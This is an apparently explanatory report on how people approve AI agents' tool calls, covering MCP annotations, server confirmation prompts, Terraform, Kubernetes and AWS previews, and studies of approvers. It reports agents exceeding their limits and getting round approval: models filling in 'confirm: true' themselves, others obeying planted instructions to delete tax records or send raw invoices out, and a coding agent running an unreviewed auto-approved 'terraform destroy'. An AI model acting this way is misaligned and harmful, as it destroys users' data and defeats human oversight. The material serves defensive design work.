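Many clients don't ask for approval before running a tool call. Yao and colleagues traced the source code of 41 popular open-source clients, 25 of them finished applications and 16 toolkits for building agents. By default, 32 clients (16 applications and all 16 toolkits) had no approval step for ordinary tool calls, and seven did. Users and developers can change these defaults, and closed-source applications seem to be stricter. When the researchers paired destructive tools with the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval.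 The figure fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source products, which they judged from documentation.

### Four hints and a deletion

A tool annotation is a field that declares a property of the tool. The protocol has had four annotations about behaviour since March 2025, and it calls them hints because nobody guarantees that they are accurate. In a March 2026 blog post, *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol gave an example of what a client could do with each:

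| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Possible client action when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false | skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy as well as add | true | show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating the same call has no further effect | false | retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with outside parties | true | check the output for untrusted content |

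If a server sets no hints for a tool, the client should assume by default that the tool may destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. A server therefore adds information only when it sets a hint to a reassuring value. Setting `destructiveHint` to true, for example, means the same as leaving it out.

The documentation of Nuxt, a framework for building websites, has an example of a deletion tool with all four hints. In the protocol's JSON it would look like this:

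```json
{
  "name": "delete-user",
  "description": "Delete a user account",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "userId": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["userId"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

This definition is careful by the protocol's standards. An approver who sees a call to the tool with a `userId` can tell from the hints that it makes a destructive change, but the word "delete" already made that clear. The hints don't show whose account it is, and would be the same for an abandoned test account as for the company's largest customer. They also don't show whether the user's files will be deleted with the account or whether anyone can restore it.

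`idempotentHint` could falsely reassure an approver. It means that deleting the same user a second time does no additional harm, but the approver is worried about the first deletion. The meaning of `openWorldHint` depends on where the server runs, because "external" may mean outside the company's network or outside the user's own machine.

The same four values would have helped little in the earlier incidents. Deleting an app and deleting a whole site are both destructive, so `destructiveHint` could not have exposed Atlassian's mistake. Railway's `volumeDelete` would have carried the same hint before and after the company added its 48-hour delay, because the hint marks a change as destructive or additive, whether or not it can be reversed. The request that eventually led to the loss of UniSuper's private cloud created something, so a server could have set the hint to false in good faith,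 and a client that trusted it might have skipped the approval.

Hints about single tools also don't show the dangers of combining them. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, receives content from strangers and can send information out. Researchers have demonstrated an attack of this kind with a calendar server, a tool for running code and a malicious event description. An email search tool that is harmless in one session can help steal data in another, even though its annotations haven't changed.

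### Whether to believe the hints

When contributors first proposed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wrote that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title.

The contributors compromised by calling all the annotations hints, requiring clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. The documentation of the official C# toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position because it tells clients "never" to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

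A client that ignores a server's annotations under Hosmer's rule falls back on the pessimistic defaults, so it loses only claims that a tool is safer than those defaults assume. Those are the claims a dishonest server would fake, since a false claim that a tool is read-only can mean that nobody is asked to approve the call, whereas a false claim that it is destructive leads to an unnecessary prompt.

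The compromise does not specify what makes a server trusted. According to the March post, most clients trust a server once it is installed. That is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers, but it means anyone who installs a stranger's server also accepts the stranger's description of it.

Even an honest server's annotations can be wrong, and many servers provide none. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), Afsar examined 2,766 tools from 195 servers and found that 58.8% of the tools had no annotations. No server annotated only some of its tools. None of the tools had a fatal schema error, so the part of the definition that a validator uses was in good order, but the part about consequences was often missing.

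Trofimov and Novikov, in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from 4,838 live servers, with one publisher heavily represented. `destructiveHint` appeared on 65.8% of the tools, but it has no meaning for a tool that is also marked read-only, and excluding those tools lowers the share to 12.9%. Only 3.1% of all the tools were declared destructive.

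These two surveys counted declarations without checking whether they were true, but Yao and colleagues compared annotations with code. Of the destructive tools their software identified, about 5.4% were labelled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step on the server. When they added tools the software had missed, the figure rose to at least 10.6%. Some of these labels may be defensible, because human annotators thought a few of the actions counted as destructive, such as renaming a project, were reversible or harmless.

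The study by Shi and colleagues, the source of the first section's examples of undisclosed behaviour, covers names, schemas and descriptions but not annotations. It found at least one mismatched tool on 35% of servers. In one case, a tool described as a weather forecast looked up exchange rates. Because 8.27% of the servers accounted for 60.3% of the faults, one wrong description is a good reason to doubt the server's other descriptions.

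Shi and colleagues recommend that registries check for such faults before listing a server. On 400 hand-labelled tools, their automated checker found 97.5% of the mismatches, and 96% of its alarms were correct. A registry would have to repeat the check after each update, and could run it only on servers whose code it can see.

### What clients do with the hints

In March 2026 the maintainers reported that no client displayed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest feature in production was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had turned on. The maintainers attributed the uneven adoption partly to disagreement between developers of autonomous agents, who see confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the agent in a sandbox, and large organisations, which want more annotations than exist.

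By November a few clients used the hints to decide whether to ask for approval. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, skipped the prompt for tools marked non-destructive and either read-only or confined to a closed domain. Microsoft's editor VS Code skipped it for read-only tools. In 39 of the 41 clients that Yao and colleagues examined, marking a tool as destructive made no difference, because the client either asked anyway or never asked. Railway's marks on its destructive tools would therefore have no effect in most of these clients.

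Yao and colleagues studied whether a prompt appears, not what it displays. Even where hints now have an effect, they may determine only whether the approver sees the call, without helping the approver understand it.

Clients could make much better use of the hints they already receive. Yao and colleagues calculated that if all 25 applications asked about every tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, the share of pairs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among tools that the researchers' software wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs that require the user to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who must approve that many harmless calls are likely to stop reading the prompts.

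### Annotations for one particular call

Some unnecessary prompts arise because one tool performs several operations. A tool called `manage_files` that can read, write and delete must declare itself destructive, so a cautious client asks for approval even when the agent only wants to read. SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, proposed a remedy called tool resolution. (The username belongs to Sam Morrow of GitHub, and a SEP is a formal proposal to change the protocol.) Before running the call, the client would send the server the intended arguments:

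```json
{
  "method": "tools/resolve",
  "params": {
    "name": "manage_files",
    "arguments": { "action": "read" }
  }
}
```

The server would return the tool's definition with annotations for that call:

```json
{
  "tool": {
    "name": "manage_files",
    "annotations": {
      "readOnlyHint": true,
      "destructiveHint": false
    }
  }
}
```

The client could then allow the read and still ask for approval before a deletion. The annotations published in advance would describe the tool's worst case, and clients would fall back on them if a server didn't support the new request.

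The first version returned only annotations. A reviewer, findleyr, warned that the protocol might end up with several separate checks before every call, so SamMorrowDrums changed it to return a whole tool definition. Later additions could then use the same exchange to report an operation's cost or the permissions it needs. GitHub would like its server to request access to private repositories only when a call involves one, but with a fixed definition the server has to request the broadest access from the start.

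Returning the whole definition created a new problem, because the returned input schema could differ from the original and the arguments the client had just sent might no longer be valid. Connor Peet of Microsoft, writing as connor4312, liked the proposal but asked what a client should do in that case. Peet also asked whether servers should declare support for individual tools instead of for the server as a whole, and when a client could skip the request. SamMorrowDrums replied that a client would gain nothing from the request if it wasn't going to prompt the user anyway, for instance because the user had turned confirmations off.

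The new annotations would add nothing for the first section's `delete_resource`, because deleting an empty test folder and deleting the customer database are both destructive. The exchange is more promising because the server receives the identifier before the call runs and can look it up. The server replies with a whole tool definition, so it could apparently replace "Delete a resource" with a description that names the database, although the client would have to display that text to the approver.

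Tool resolution would also send the arguments to the server before anyone had approved them, although the protocol recommends showing inputs to the user first to prevent data leaks. If an agent had put a password in an argument, the server would already have it by the time the user refused.

SEP-1862 has been a draft since February 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April, lists it with three other drafts. SEP-2417 concerns model preferences for tools. SEP-1913, by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would label data as sensitive, private or possibly malicious, so that a client could tighten its approvals after the agent had read such data. SEP-1984 proposes a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner objected to an early draft of SEP-1984 that it wasn't clear how the annotations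 would change a client's behavior. The same objection applies to any addition that clients might store but never show.

None of the four was among the accepted or final proposals in the Model Context Protocol's official index in late October 2026, and the late November index did not include them either. The protocol's next release is due on 30 March 2027. Its roadmap, updated in November, does not list tool resolution or hints about tool behaviour among its priorities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The roadmap doesn't rule them out, but proposals outside the priorities wait longer and have to meet a higher standard.

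### Handles in place of sessions

The July 2026 revision gave server developers a new reason to put opaque strings into calls. Until then, a server could keep information in a session, a record that linked one request to the next. A shopping server could store the user's basket in the session, and the agent could add a pair of shoes without mentioning the basket.

Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, explains why the maintainers dropped sessions. Clients had no common rule for how long a session lasted. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, which would have emptied the shopping basket each time, while many desktop applications kept one session for as long as they ran. A session also gave all its information the same scope. Several agents shopping together need to share a basket, but each needs its own browser, and one session can't provide both.

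Handles, such as the first section's `bsk_a1b2c3` for a basket, replaced sessions and let the model decide what to share. Large services such as Linear, Notion and GitHub already used issue and page identifiers this way. Few servers have to change. Alexander cites a survey of 1,000 open-source servers in which 90% didn't use the session identifier and 2.5% stored application data under it.

The change helps approvers tell calls apart. Under sessions, two calls that added shoes to different baskets could be identical because the basket was part of the server's hidden state, but with handles the calls differ. The revision also forbids a server from changing its list of tools as a side effect of another call, so connecting to a database can no longer make new tools appear that the user has not seen. The list may still change for other reasons, such as a new version of the server.

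The handle is still opaque, as the specification's guidance recommends. Alexander contrasts `bsk_a1b2c3` with `cart_user42_2026-03-11`, whose visible structure encourages parsing and guessing. The second would be far more useful to an approver because it appears to give the owner and the date.

The security reason is stronger when the server can't identify its callers. If users log in, the guidance says the server should check on every call that the caller may use the handle, so guessing a handle doesn't give access. Alexander compares such handles to GitHub's pull request numbers, which are consecutive and easy to guess but do no harm because access depends on the account. On a server without logins, anyone who has the handle can use it, so it needs at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. Handles also end up in chat logs and in instructions to other agents, where strangers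 may see them.

In either case, the server can keep the handle random and still inform the approver by sending a readable label with it, which the client displays and nobody uses for access. Even the recommended `bsk_`, a type prefix like Stripe's, would let an approver see that the call concerns a basket and not a browser.

The call that creates a handle often shows what the handle refers to. Alexander recommends that creation tools take their settings as arguments, as in `create_context(cluster="staging")`. Anyone approving that call can see the word "staging". A later call to delete something in the same context contains only the handle, so the approver has to find the earlier call to learn whether the handle refers to staging or production. PocketOS's agent had guessed wrong about this same distinction.

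A client could find the earlier call automatically and display it, but Alexander acknowledges that nothing in the protocol marks a string as a handle, and that the client would have to infer from names and descriptions which tool creates the handle and which tools use it. Alexander suggests that a later proposal could add a way to declare this link, mainly so that software can tell which values are still in use. The earlier call may also be missing from the conversation, since a user can carry a handle from one chat to another.

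The guidance is more helpful about expiry. It recommends that servers state in the creation tool's description how long the data lasts, for example that baskets expire after 24 hours without use. If Google's internal tool had followed such a rule, whoever set up UniSuper's private cloud would have been able to see its one-year term, provided the description's author knew about it.

### A question from the server

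The server knows what an opaque identifier refers to, and the protocol lets it put a question to the user before it acts. The protocol calls this elicitation. Suppose the server from the first section receives the call to delete the resource with the long UUID. Instead of a result, it can return this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_delete": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
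      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Delete the production database 'orders' and its 6 backups? This cannot be undone.",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "confirm": { "type": "boolean" }
          },
          "required": ["confirm"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "eyJpZCI6IjdmM2M5YTUy..."
}
```

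The client displays the message. If the user agrees, the client sends the original call again with the answer attached:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_resource",
  "arguments": {
    "id": "7f3c9a52-1e08-4b6d-9c47-d20b8e6fa135",
    "options": {}
  },
  "inputResponses": {
    "confirm_delete": {
      "action": "accept",
      "content": { "confirm": true }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "eyJpZCI6IjdmM2M5YTUy..."
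}
```

The client returns the `requestState` string unchanged, so any copy of the server can continue from where the first one stopped. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that a server may ask a question only while handling a client request, so every question traces back to something a user or an agent started.

This message comes closer than anything else in the protocol to what an approver needs. It can name the target and the environment, mention the backups, and warn that the deletion is irreversible. The call that destroyed PocketOS's database included none of this information. But the server supplies the message, so it can be deliberately false, and a careless developer can write only "Are you sure?" The protocol does not specify what a confirmation must contain. A full effect preview, which the server would compute from the planned change, would show the approver more.

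This helps only if a person answers. The official Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol has a module called *resolve* (unrelated to `tools/resolve`) that lets a developer declare that a parameter's value comes from the answer to such a question. The toolkit then asks the question before the tool's code runs and does not take the value from the model.

Few servers use elicitation. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the registry have no confirmation step on the server. Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories in their sample mentioned elicitation, and 19 of those contained a total of 168 tools that asked for confirmation by default before a destructive action.

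Most of the 168 tools could also act without the user answering the question. Only eight of the 41 clients relayed such questions to the user by default. When the client couldn't relay the question, 38 tools refused to act, 30 went ahead without asking, and 100 accepted a confirmation argument that the model could set itself. One server in the registry asks for confirmation before dropping a database but drops it anyway if the client can't relay the question. Cline, a popular coding assistant, by default neither relays questions nor asks for approval, so no person would see the call.

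An argument such as `confirm: true`, which Railway's local server also requires, is a weak substitute for the user's approval. Yao and colleagues built a test server that required this argument and asked agents to delete an old note. In 135 of 160 runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash included `confirm: true` in its first call, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user.

In another test the researchers hid an instruction in the list of notes, telling the agent to delete some tax records as well. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never did. When the instruction didn't mention the confirmation argument, the other four models, all inexpensive, tried to delete the records 169 times. In 127 of those attempts they supplied the argument themselves and deleted the records. Stronger models may resist the hidden instruction more often, but the argument would still record the model's decision instead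 of a person's.

Servers and clients each tend to rely on the other to ask for confirmation. The developer of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned its confirmations off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most of the clients in the study do not. The specification does not settle what a server should do when it can't ask for confirmation.

Refusing to act whenever the user can't be reached would be safe, but it would make many tools unusable with today's clients. If every destructive tool did this, 71% of the pairings with the 25 applications would end in a refusal. Some refusals would come even after the user had approved the call in the client's own prompt, because the server can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting clients declare that they obtain a person's approval, so that servers would refuse only when nobody had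 been asked. This would prevent needless refusals, but if the server then skipped its own confirmation prompt, the user would have approved the bare identifier without seeing the name of the database.

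## Terraform, Kubernetes and AWS: previews of a change before it runs

Before running a call, a server can work out what the call would do and show the approver an effect preview, which can contain much more information than a tool's name and an identifier. Engineers who manage servers, networks and databases used such previews long before AI agents began making these calls. Their coverage varies widely. Terraform lists every resource it would create, change or destroy, while AWS's `DryRun` flag reports only whether the caller has permission.

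### How Terraform computes a plan

Terraform, a tool made by HashiCorp, manages infrastructure from configuration files. An engineer describes the database that should exist, and Terraform works out which requests to send. Its state file records the real object behind each entry in the configuration. Terraform reaches each cloud service through a provider, a plug-in that translates between Terraform and the service's API.

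HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes three steps. Terraform first reads the current settings of the objects it has on record, so that it picks up changes someone made by hand. It then compares the configuration with this refreshed state, and finally lists the actions that would make the real objects match the configuration. None of this changes the infrastructure. Each action in the list has a mark:

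| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `+` | create |
| `~` | update in place |
| `-` | destroy |
| `-/+` | destroy, then create a replacement |

The plan therefore uses more of the first section's formula than the call does, because it also takes into account the current state of the system and the provider's information about which settings the service can change on an existing object.

### One edited word and an empty database

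Suppose a company keeps its orders in a MySQL database on AWS, and an engineer or an agent edits one line of the configuration:

```diff
 resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
-  engine = "mysql"
+  engine = "mariadb"
```

MariaDB began as a copy of MySQL and the two are still similar, so a reviewer could take this for a modest upgrade. But the engine is a setting that forces a replacement. AWS's *UpdateReplacePolicy attribute* uses this same edit as its example of a change that makes CloudFormation, AWS's own counterpart to Terraform, replace a database. An invented Terraform plan for the edit, shortened and in the format of HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, looks like this:

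```text
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ address = "orders.example.com" -> (known after apply)
      ~ engine  = "mysql" -> "mariadb" # forces replacement
      ~ id      = "db-7F3C9A52" -> (known after apply)
        # (41 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Although the edit changes only one word, the plan shows that Terraform will destroy the whole database, with a comment beside the line responsible. The totals also help, because a reviewer expecting "1 to change" would see "1 to destroy".

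The plan doesn't show that the new database will be empty, so the reader has to know that Terraform recreates the database but not the orders in it. The plan also hides settings that stay the same, and one of them could be `skip_final_snapshot`. That setting may have been in the configuration for years without any effect, but it takes effect when this edit replaces the database.

Terraform can also print a plan as JSON, which suits an automated reviewer. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the JSON lists a replacement as the actions `delete` and `create`, with the reason `replace_because_cannot_update`. A rule can block every plan that contains `delete` for a database without interpreting any prose. HashiCorp's policy tool, Sentinel, tests planned results this way.

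### What a plan leaves out

Some values don't exist yet when Terraform computes the plan. AWS assigns the new database's address only when it creates the database, so Terraform prints "(known after apply)" in the plan in its place. This is usually harmless, but an approver can't check a setting that depends on the address.

Other values exist, but the printed plan masks them. In the tutorial, changing a resource's secret key forces Terraform to replace the resource, and the printed plan shows the key as "(sensitive value)". But the saved plan file contains the secret in plain text, so a team that sends the full file to a language model for review also sends the secret.

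A Terraform plan covers only what the provider models. It lists a database's settings but not its rows, the applications that will lose their connection, or the customers who use those applications. Terraform can also plan to invoke a Lambda function, which is code that a customer has stored with AWS. The plan can show that the function will run but not what its code does, so an approver would have to read the code separately.

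Terraform's first step also reads only the objects in its records. If the state file is missing, Terraform doesn't search the account for existing servers and plans to create everything a second time. Engineers can also choose options that make the plan less complete. `-refresh=false` saves time by not reading the real system, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect. `-target` limits the plan to chosen resources and their dependencies. An approver therefore needs to know which options were used to produce the plan.

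A Terraform plan for a hundred resources can be thousands of lines long, far more than most people will read carefully. The totals at the end still show an unexpected deletion, but not which resource it affects. Filtering the JSON for deletions could leave only a few entries to read, but it would miss harmful in-place updates, such as a firewall change that opens a database to the internet.

### Tying the approval to what runs

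Someone else may change the system between the review and the execution. HashiCorp calls an unsaved plan "speculative" and warns that its predicted effect may no longer hold when the change runs. If a team reviews such a plan in the morning and runs `terraform apply` in the afternoon, Terraform computes a new plan and, by default, prompts for approval. People who think they have already reviewed the change may not read the new plan.

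Saving the plan avoids the second computation:

```text
terraform plan -out=tfplan    # compute the changes and save them
terraform show tfplan         # print them for the approver
terraform apply tfplan        # carry out those changes
```

The last command performs only the changes in the file, even on another machine or at a later time. HashiCorp notes that it runs immediately, without asking for approval, because its main use is in automated systems where the review comes earlier. (The same tutorial prints a confirmation question after applying a saved plan to destroy everything, which contradicts the note.)

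An approver who sees only the command `terraform apply tfplan` can't tell what it will change. The plan file isn't in a readable format, and an agent could replace it after the review without changing its name. A client could solve this by displaying the output of `terraform show` next to the command, and by recording a hash of the reviewed file and refusing to apply a file that doesn't match.

A saved plan fixes which actions will run, but the data they affect can still change. If the orders database was an empty trial when the reviewer approved replacing it but has since taken real orders, applying the plan destroys those orders.

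### Kubernetes runs the request without storing the result

Kubernetes runs packaged programs, called containers, across a group of computers. Clients send its API server a description of an object, such as a pod (one or more containers that run together). The server passes the request through admission controllers, which can reject or alter it, before storing the description. Separate programs called controllers then make the real system match the stored description.

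A server-side dry run puts a request through the same stages and stops before the storage. The client asks for it with a parameter in the address:

```text
POST /api/v1/namespaces/test/pods?dryRun=All
```

In a server-side dry run, Kubernetes fills in the defaults, runs the admission controllers, validates the result and returns the object it would have stored. An approver can therefore see the effective values, including those the caller left out. That information was missing when Google's staff set up UniSuper's private cloud. According to Kubernetes documentation, a few generated values, such as random names, unique identifiers and creation times, will probably differ in the real run.

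According to the Kubernetes documentation, a request with `?dryRun` and no value allows side effects, so an approver who sees "dryRun" in a request must also check that its value is `All`.

A Kubernetes dry run requires the same permission as the real request, so an organisation can't use Kubernetes' permissions to let an agent preview deletions but not perform them. It would have to put a program between the agent and Kubernetes that holds the credential and forwards only dry runs until a person approves the deletion.

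Some admission controllers make previews harder because they have side effects when they handle a request. *KEP-576*, the Kubernetes design proposal for previews, gives the example of a controller that adjusts the remaining quota as each request arrives. Without special treatment, every preview would use up quota for an object that was never created.

The server's built-in admission controllers all support dry runs, but organisations can add others as webhooks, which are separate web services that the server calls. Whoever configures a webhook must declare its side effects in the `sideEffects` field. `None` means the webhook has no side effects, and `NoneOnDryRun` means it may have some but suppresses them during a dry run.

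If a webhook that would handle the request has neither declaration, the server doesn't send it the dry-run request and returns an error to the client, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. The approver then gets no preview, which is safer than a preview that changes something or omits the webhook's alterations. This was already the rule when Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) presented the feature.

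Under this rule, one undeclared webhook can block other software. In 2020, Juju, Canonical's deployment tool, created a webhook without dry-run support. Koski reported in *Juju 2.8 creates admission webhook without dry run support* that Istio, which manages network traffic between programs, then couldn't finish its setup because it validates the existing infrastructure as it starts. Juju's developers released a fix.

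The webhook's owner supplies the declaration and the server can't confirm it, as with the Model Context Protocol's hints, so a webhook wrongly marked `None` could still change something during a preview. But most of the protocol's clients treat a tool the same way whatever its hints are, while a missing declaration in Kubernetes produces an error that somebody has to fix.

A successful dry run tests only the first part of what a request sets off. Knative, which extends Kubernetes for running web applications, warns users that during a dry run the controllers take no action, no pods start and nothing contacts external systems. A configuration can pass the dry run and then fail when applied because the program it names won't start.

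This limit matters most for deletions. When a client deletes an object, Kubernetes marks it with a deletion time, and controllers then clean up before the object disappears. A dry run doesn't store this mark, so the clean-up never begins and the preview can't list what it would remove. The object may contain the names of pending clean-up steps, called finalizers. But a name like `url.io/neat-finalization`, from Kubernetes' documentation, shows an approver only that some program will act.

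### Permission and replacement at AWS

EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, has a `DryRun` parameter that does much less. Someone could add it to a command that permanently removes a machine:

```text
aws ec2 terminate-instances --instance-ids i-1234567890abcdef0 --dry-run
```

According to AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2*, a dry-run call checks the caller's permissions without carrying out the operation. It returns the error `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. Neither error shows what the machine does or whether its data would survive the operation.

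The parameter is useful for testing access rules, but its name is easy to misunderstand. If an agent reports that a dry run succeeded, an approver who learned the term from Kubernetes may think somebody has examined the consequences. According to AWS, its key management service has a parameter of the same name that also checks whether the caller has specified the arguments correctly.

CloudFormation builds a group of resources, called a stack, from a template. Engineers can preview an update to the stack as a change set, and nothing changes until someone executes the change set, according to AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets*. For each resource to be modified, the preview reports whether the update will replace it, in a field called `Replacement` that contains `True`, `False` or `Conditional`.

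AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks* includes an update that changes three parameters of one virtual machine:

| Parameter | New value | Does the change recreate the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| `Purpose` | `production` | never |
| `InstanceType` | `t2.small` | under some conditions |
| `KeyPairName` | `MyNewKeyName` | always |

Changing the name of the login key destroys the machine. A reviewer reading only the parameters might worry most about the first because it contains the word "production", although it is just a label. CloudFormation applies the most drastic of the three behaviours, so the change set reports `Replacement` as `True`. A value of `Conditional` means that the replacement depends on something the preview can't determine, and a cautious approver would treat it as a possible deletion.

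For the orders database, an invented and shortened entry in a change set might read:

```json
{
  "Action": "Modify",
  "ResourceType": "AWS::RDS::DBInstance",
  "LogicalResourceId": "OrdersDatabase",
  "Replacement": "True",
  "PolicyAction": "ReplaceAndDelete"
}
```

The first field is misleading by itself, since "Modify" here includes destroying the database and building a new one. But according to AWS's *ResourceChange*, `PolicyAction` shows the approver whether CloudFormation will delete the old resource, keep it or take a snapshot. Terraform's plan may hide this information.

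If the template has no policy for replaced resources, CloudFormation deletes the old resource by default. It also deletes the old resource if the policy specifies a snapshot but that type of resource doesn't support one, so reading the template isn't always enough to tell whether a copy will be kept. Databases support snapshots, so a one-line policy would preserve a copy of the orders database.

Ordinary CloudFormation change sets compare the new template with the previous one and ignore manual changes. In November 2025, AWS introduced drift-aware change sets, which also read the live system (AWS, 2025). AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* explains that each old value has a label showing whether CloudFormation read it from the real resource or took it from the last deployment. Approvers can therefore tell which parts of the preview rely on older information, as some still do for resource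 types that drift-aware change sets can't read.

The new version changes the update as well as the preview. When CloudFormation runs the change set, it brings resources back into line with the template, even where the engineer's edit didn't touch them. A team that chose the new version only for a more accurate preview could undo a colleague's emergency repair, although the change set would list the reversal first.

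CloudFormation addresses one cause of outdated previews. When someone executes a change set, it deletes the stack's other change sets, since they were compared with the stack as it was before the change.

AWS also uses change sets to determine which updates need a separate approval. For the managed service in which AWS operates customers' infrastructure, AWS's *Stack from CloudFormation Template* describes an approval step mainly for updates that would remove or replace resources. Whether a request to update a stack needs this step therefore depends on the preview. The proposed tool resolution would bring a simpler form of this to the Model Context Protocol, with annotations for a particular call.

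### A destroy plan that nobody reviewed

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used Terraform to destroy the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free data courses. The platform held two and a half years of students' work. The community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, was using the agent to move a second website to AWS. To save a few dollars a month, he told the agent to put that site in the same Terraform project as the course platform, although the agent had advised keeping them apart.

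*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, by Grigorev, describes two Terraform plans that were handled very differently. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure. Its first plan would have created all of it again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He saw at once that something was wrong. But the agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts and had already begun applying the plan, so he could stop it only after it had created some duplicates.

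The agent then started deleting the duplicates one at a time. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file across in an archive, and the agent unpacked it over the current one without his noticing. When the agent suggested that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner, he agreed, since Terraform had created the duplicates. The command names no resources and destroys whatever the state file lists, and the file now listed the production system.

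Terraform normally computes a plan for this command too, then waits for someone to type "yes". The agent ran it with automatic approval. Terraform would still have had to work out which resources to destroy, including the production database. Grigorev had approved the agent's description of the command, but nobody reviewed the list of resources before the deletion began. Fortune (2026) names the setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause, but that mistake alone had produced only duplicates. The deletion also required the swapped state file and the skipped review.

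Grigorev would probably have caught the error if he had seen the second plan. An hour earlier he had recognised a wrong plan from its length alone, and this one would have marked his course database for destruction. The plan would not have listed the database's automated snapshots as separate resources, because Terraform doesn't manage them. AWS deleted the snapshots along with the database, and Grigorev found out when he tried to restore one. AWS support found a copy that he couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

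His agents no longer run Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He moved the state file to shared storage, began keeping backups that Terraform doesn't control, and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. The AWS protection works even when nobody reads the plan, because AWS blocks deletion of the database until someone turns the protection off.

Grigorev told Rootly that the stronger measure would be to give an agent no access to production. He kept both projects in one AWS account anyway, since he works alone and didn't want the extra administration. He also thinks he is still overconfident about his Terraform skills, which weakens a procedure that relies on him to read every plan.

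## Experiments on what approvers catch

Grigorev's new procedure depends on one person reading every Terraform plan correctly. Several studies in 2026 measured how often people, and the models increasingly replacing them as approvers, approve actions they should have refused.

### Four versions of an approval prompt

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and asked each to approve or refuse 12 actions that an AI agent had proposed. Six of the actions were harmless and six broke a rule set by the agent's user. The agent's tasks had up to 12 steps and involved email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing.

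In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. An approver can recognise the violation only by knowing what went into the file several steps earlier.

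Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The first gave a short description of the action, as an ordinary approval prompt does, and the second added the exact arguments. The third also included the user's rule and a log of every earlier event in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around a statement of what the action would do. Twenty people used each interface, so each row below covers 120 unsafe and 120 harmless requests:

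| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts with a consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

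The second row is the most relevant to typed tool calls because the Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs, and the volunteers in that group saw exactly that. They still approved 52 of the 120 unsafe requests, only 14 fewer than the group that saw just a short description.

Approvers could not have caught most of the violations by reading more closely. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests were like the invoice example, with nothing wrong in the arguments themselves. In the other third, the arguments contained the problem, such as a prohibited recipient, but the second interface didn't show the rule that prohibited it. The third interface showed the rule, and its users still approved 10 of the 40 requests whose arguments broke it, so some of the errors were oversights.

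The 43.3% may make exact arguments look more useful to approvers than they are. If the second group judged the same mix of requests, it approved at most 52 of the 80 unsafe requests whose arguments looked innocent, or 65%, compared with 90% of the harmless requests. Something about the unsafe requests must therefore have made people suspicious, and the deletion call in the first section would give an approver no such clue. Hossain and colleagues did not test calls with opaque identifiers or hidden defaults, so we can only guess how people would do on them, but there is little reason to expect better results.

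### A statement of the consequence

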